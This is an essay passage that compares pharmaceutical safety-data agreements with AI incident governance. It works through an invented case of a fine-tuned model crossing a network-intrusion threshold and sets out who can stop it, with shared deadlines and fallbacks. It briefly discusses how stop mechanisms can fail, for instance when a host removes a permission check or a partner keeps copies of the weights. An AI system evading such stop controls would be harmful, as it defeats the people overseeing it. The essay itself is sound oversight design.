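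Two or more drug companies often sell the same medicine. Suppose a company in Boston licenses a drug to a partner in Osaka, and a Japanese patient suffers liver failure. One case may be a coincidence, but five cases in three countries would be a warning, and someone has to see all five to recognize it. The companies therefore sign a safety data exchange agreement, also called a pharmacovigilance agreement.

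1. Any employee or contractor who hears of a suspected harm tells their company's safety department, often within one working day. They don't need proof that the drug caused it. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, someone who reported the case, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction.
2. The partner sends the report to the company that keeps the global safety database. The agreement sets a deadline in days, with less time for deaths and other serious cases.
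3. The database's owner removes duplicates, assesses whether the drug could have caused the harm and looks for patterns across countries.
4. The agreement assigns one company to report to each country's regulator, so that no case goes unreported and none goes in twice.
5. A joint committee discusses new warnings or a withdrawal. The agreement usually states who decides if the committee can't agree, and leaves each company free to meet its own legal duties.
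6. The companies regularly compare their lists of cases to find any that got lost, and may audit each other.

The law limits how long drug companies and their partners can take to report safety problems. In the European Union, the company that holds the licence to sell a drug must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days and others within 90. The 15 days start when any of its staff or contractors has the minimum information needed for a report, so a slow contractor leaves the licence holder less time. American rules let a distributor named on the label send its reports to the licence holder instead of the regulator, but it must do so within five days.

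European law also requires each licence holder to name a qualified person responsible for drug safety. This person must live and work in the EU, have authority over the company's safety system, and be available to regulators around the clock, with a backup for absences. A company can pay a partner to do the work but can't transfer the legal responsibility.

### How well does the drug system work?

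The agreements' effect is difficult to measure because regulators expect all partners to have one, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Partners can act together quickly to stop a shared product. In February 2005, Biogen Idec and Elan suspended sales of Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug they shared, about three months after American regulators had approved it. Two patients in a trial had developed a rare brain infection, and one had died. The drug returned in 2006 with tighter controls. The case does not show that the companies' agreement was the reason they could act together.

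The reporting system misses many adverse drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Deadlines don't guarantee prompt reports. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) found that manufacturers missed the 15-day limit for about a tenth of their reports of serious and unexpected reactions to the American regulator, and that reports involving a death were more likely to be late.

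A corporate group can also lose reports before they reach its database. In 2012, British inspectors found that Roche had not properly assessed some 80,000 reports from a patient support programme in the United States, including 15,161 reports of deaths. Many of these patients were already seriously ill, and European regulators later concluded that the missing reports did not change the medicines' balance of benefits and risks. But Roche could not have known that beforehand. The programme's staff collected safety information without treating it as such. An AI company's sales team might similarly treat a customer's complaint about a strange answer as a service problem.

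Sharing information does not guarantee the same decision everywhere. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines withdrawn because of adverse reactions. Only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in one country. Some differences may have been sensible, since countries differ in their diseases and in the other treatments available.

The comparison between drugs and AI fails in several ways. Fifteen days is far too long to wait when agents can break into a company over a weekend. A patient usually knows which drug they took, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. A pharmacist can return unsold tablets, but a partner can secretly keep a copy of a model's weights. A report describing a successful attack prompt could also help other attackers, so an AI safety database would need much tighter access controls than a list of drug side effects.

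Drug companies also have a stronger reason to comply, because a regulator can revoke the licence their sales depend on. A cloud host usually needs no licence to run a particular model. But AI companies can record every request and send alerts automatically, and an operator can stop a service in seconds, whereas a drug company has to wait for doctors and patients to notice a problem.

AI developers could adopt the parts that don't depend on a licence: a shared record, a low threshold for making the first report, deadlines that bind contractors, and a responsible person with a backup. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could draft a standard agreement so that developers and cloud hosts don't each have to negotiate their own.

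### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented, including the time limits. An American developer owns a laboratory in London and 40% of a Japanese joint venture. A Japanese telecoms company owns the other 60%. The venture has fine-tuned a copy of the developer's model to find faults in software, and runs it on a cloud host's computers in Tokyo. The venture pays a contractor to test the model every three months.

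A model crosses the developer's cybersecurity threshold if it breaks into a simulated company network in at least five of ten attempts. The original model succeeded once. At 6 p.m. on a Friday in Tokyo, the contractor finds that the fine-tuned version has succeeded six times. It is 9 a.m. in London and 1 a.m. at the developer's headquarters in California.

The table gives one possible division of powers.

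| Task | Who does it | Time limit | If that person is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Anyone at the five companies who sees a warning calls the duty officers at the parent and the venture | 1 hour after seeing it | Call the London laboratory's duty officer |
| Order a temporary stop | The parent's duty officer or the venture's safety lead; either can act alone | 1 hour after the report | The London laboratory's duty officer |
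| Carry out the stop | The cloud host | 30 minutes after the order | The host's named senior manager |
| Assess | The London laboratory, with the contractor's records and access to the model | First view in 24 hours, full assessment in 48 | A second testing contractor |
| Decide what happens next | The parent's head of safety | 72 hours after the report | A named deputy takes over after 1 hour |
| Restart | The parent's head of safety and the venture's safety lead together | None; the model stays off until both agree | Their named deputies |
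| Notify | The parent tells other companies that run the model; the venture tells its customers; each company tells its own government where necessary | Other companies: 4 hours after the stop. Anyone harmed: 24 hours after discovery. Governments: 72 hours, or sooner if the law requires | Each company's named deputy |

The table is designed to make the model easier to stop than to restart. The London laboratory does the assessment because it understands the model and does not depend on the venture's sales. But the parent owns the laboratory, so the contractor's original records go to both sides.

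The parent can order its London laboratory to follow the table, but the other companies have to agree to it. The table therefore has to be part of the joint-venture agreement, the model licence, the hosting contract and the testing contract. The hosting contract is easy to forget, but the venture is the host's customer, so the host might break its contract by obeying the parent unless the venture has given permission in advance.

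### The example with vague powers

Suppose the companies never agreed on the table, and their contracts require them only to "cooperate on safety" and act "promptly". The contractor works for the venture, so on Friday evening it emails the venture's project manager, who has gone home. On Monday he suspects a mistake and orders a second test, which confirms the result on Wednesday.

The venture's board meets on Thursday. The parent's two directors vote to suspend the model, but the telecoms company's three vote against suspension because several large customers depend on the model. On Friday, the parent asks the host to switch the model off, but the host's lawyers refuse because the venture has not agreed. The London laboratory offers to test the model itself, but the venture does not want to send its confidential version abroad.

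The two owners' chief executives finally agree to suspend the service the following Wednesday. The model has been running for 12 days since the first test. Nobody clearly broke a contract, and most of the people involved had a reasonable explanation for what they did.

### The example with the table in force

This time, the contractor calls both duty officers at 6.40 p.m. Tokyo time. At 7.10 p.m., the parent's duty officer orders a temporary stop, and the host switches the model off at 7.35, an hour and 35 minutes after the test. By 11.35 p.m., the parent has warned the other companies that run the original model, because similar fine-tuning might make their versions dangerous too.

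The London laboratory starts work on Friday morning, local time. By Saturday evening, Tokyo time, it has confirmed that the model can break into networks, but only when given a tool for running its own code. On Sunday, the parent's head of safety decides that the service can resume without that tool and with closer monitoring. The venture's safety lead agrees, and the host restarts the model at noon on Monday. The venture has lost just over 64 hours of service, most of it over a weekend.

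The participants record the evidence, objections and decisions as they go. Afterwards, the parent's internal auditor compares the record with the table and checks, for example, whether the host really needed 25 minutes to act.

The table will also cause some unnecessary stops. Suppose that three out of four warnings are mistaken, and that each mistaken stop costs the venture $3 million. The venture would then lose $9 million for every real danger it caught. That is worthwhile only if acting early prevents more than $9 million of expected harm, which seems likely for a model that can break into companies but not for one that occasionally insults its users. The venture might refuse to bear this cost alone, so the parent could agree to compensate it for mistaken stops.

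### When the companies disagree

Suppose the laboratory concludes that the model is dangerous, and the venture's engineers blame the result on an unrealistic test. The model stays off while they argue. This protects the public, but it also lets the parent put pressure on the venture by refusing a restart indefinitely. The contracts should therefore let the venture appeal to a technical expert whom both sides have chosen beforehand and who must decide within, say, five days.

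The parent might also overrule its own laboratory and allow a model that the laboratory considers dangerous. The laboratory can't veto the decision, but the head of safety would have to answer its written objection in writing and send both the objection and the reply to the parent's directors before the restart. If the venture is more cautious than the parent, its safety lead can refuse to restart the model even if the parent disagrees.

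### When local laws conflict

The London laboratory may want to see the venture's customer conversations to check whether anyone has already misused the model. Japan's privacy law restricts sending personal data abroad without consent or equivalent protection. Japan has recognised Britain's protections as equivalent, so the laboratory may be able to examine conversations that the venture can't lawfully send to California. Otherwise, the venture's staff can search the conversations in Tokyo and send only the results.

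A government might also order one company to keep an incident secret. That company might then be unable to explain why it wants a model stopped, though it could usually still order the stop. The contracts should let it do so without giving the full reason at first, and each company should have a local lawyer on call. If the law forbids interrupting a service, such as one used by an emergency department, the host could keep the model running for that customer alone, without internet access, and stop it for everyone else.

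### When the decision-maker is absent

The parent's head of safety might be on a long flight when the contractor calls. In the example, her deputy takes over after an hour, and the duty officer can stop the model before then. A deputy in another time zone helps, since the head of the London laboratory would be at work while people in California were asleep. If nobody answers, a model that has been stopped stays off.

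A list of deputies quickly becomes outdated as people change jobs and phone numbers. The companies should test it every few months by making an unannounced call and actually stopping a harmless model. An outside observer could time the exercise, which would also meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' demand for a tested stop.

### When a partner refuses to stop

If the host ignores the order, the parent will know within 30 minutes. It can call the host's senior managers, stop supplying new models, warn the venture's customers and ask a court for an urgent order. Arbitration may be slower, because under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules even an emergency arbitrator normally has up to 15 days after receiving the file to issue an order.

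The parent could also make the model's software require a new digital permission every day, but whoever controls the computers could remove that requirement, as with the barrier that might have prevented the Bing test in India.

The parent therefore has most of its power before it hands over the weights. It can insist on running the model on its own servers, or at a host that has agreed to the table and passed a test. It can also ask the telecoms company to deposit a large sum that it would lose by refusing a stop order. A partner may reject these terms and buy a model from a competitor that asks for less. The parent then has to choose between losing the sale and handing over a copy it can't switch off.
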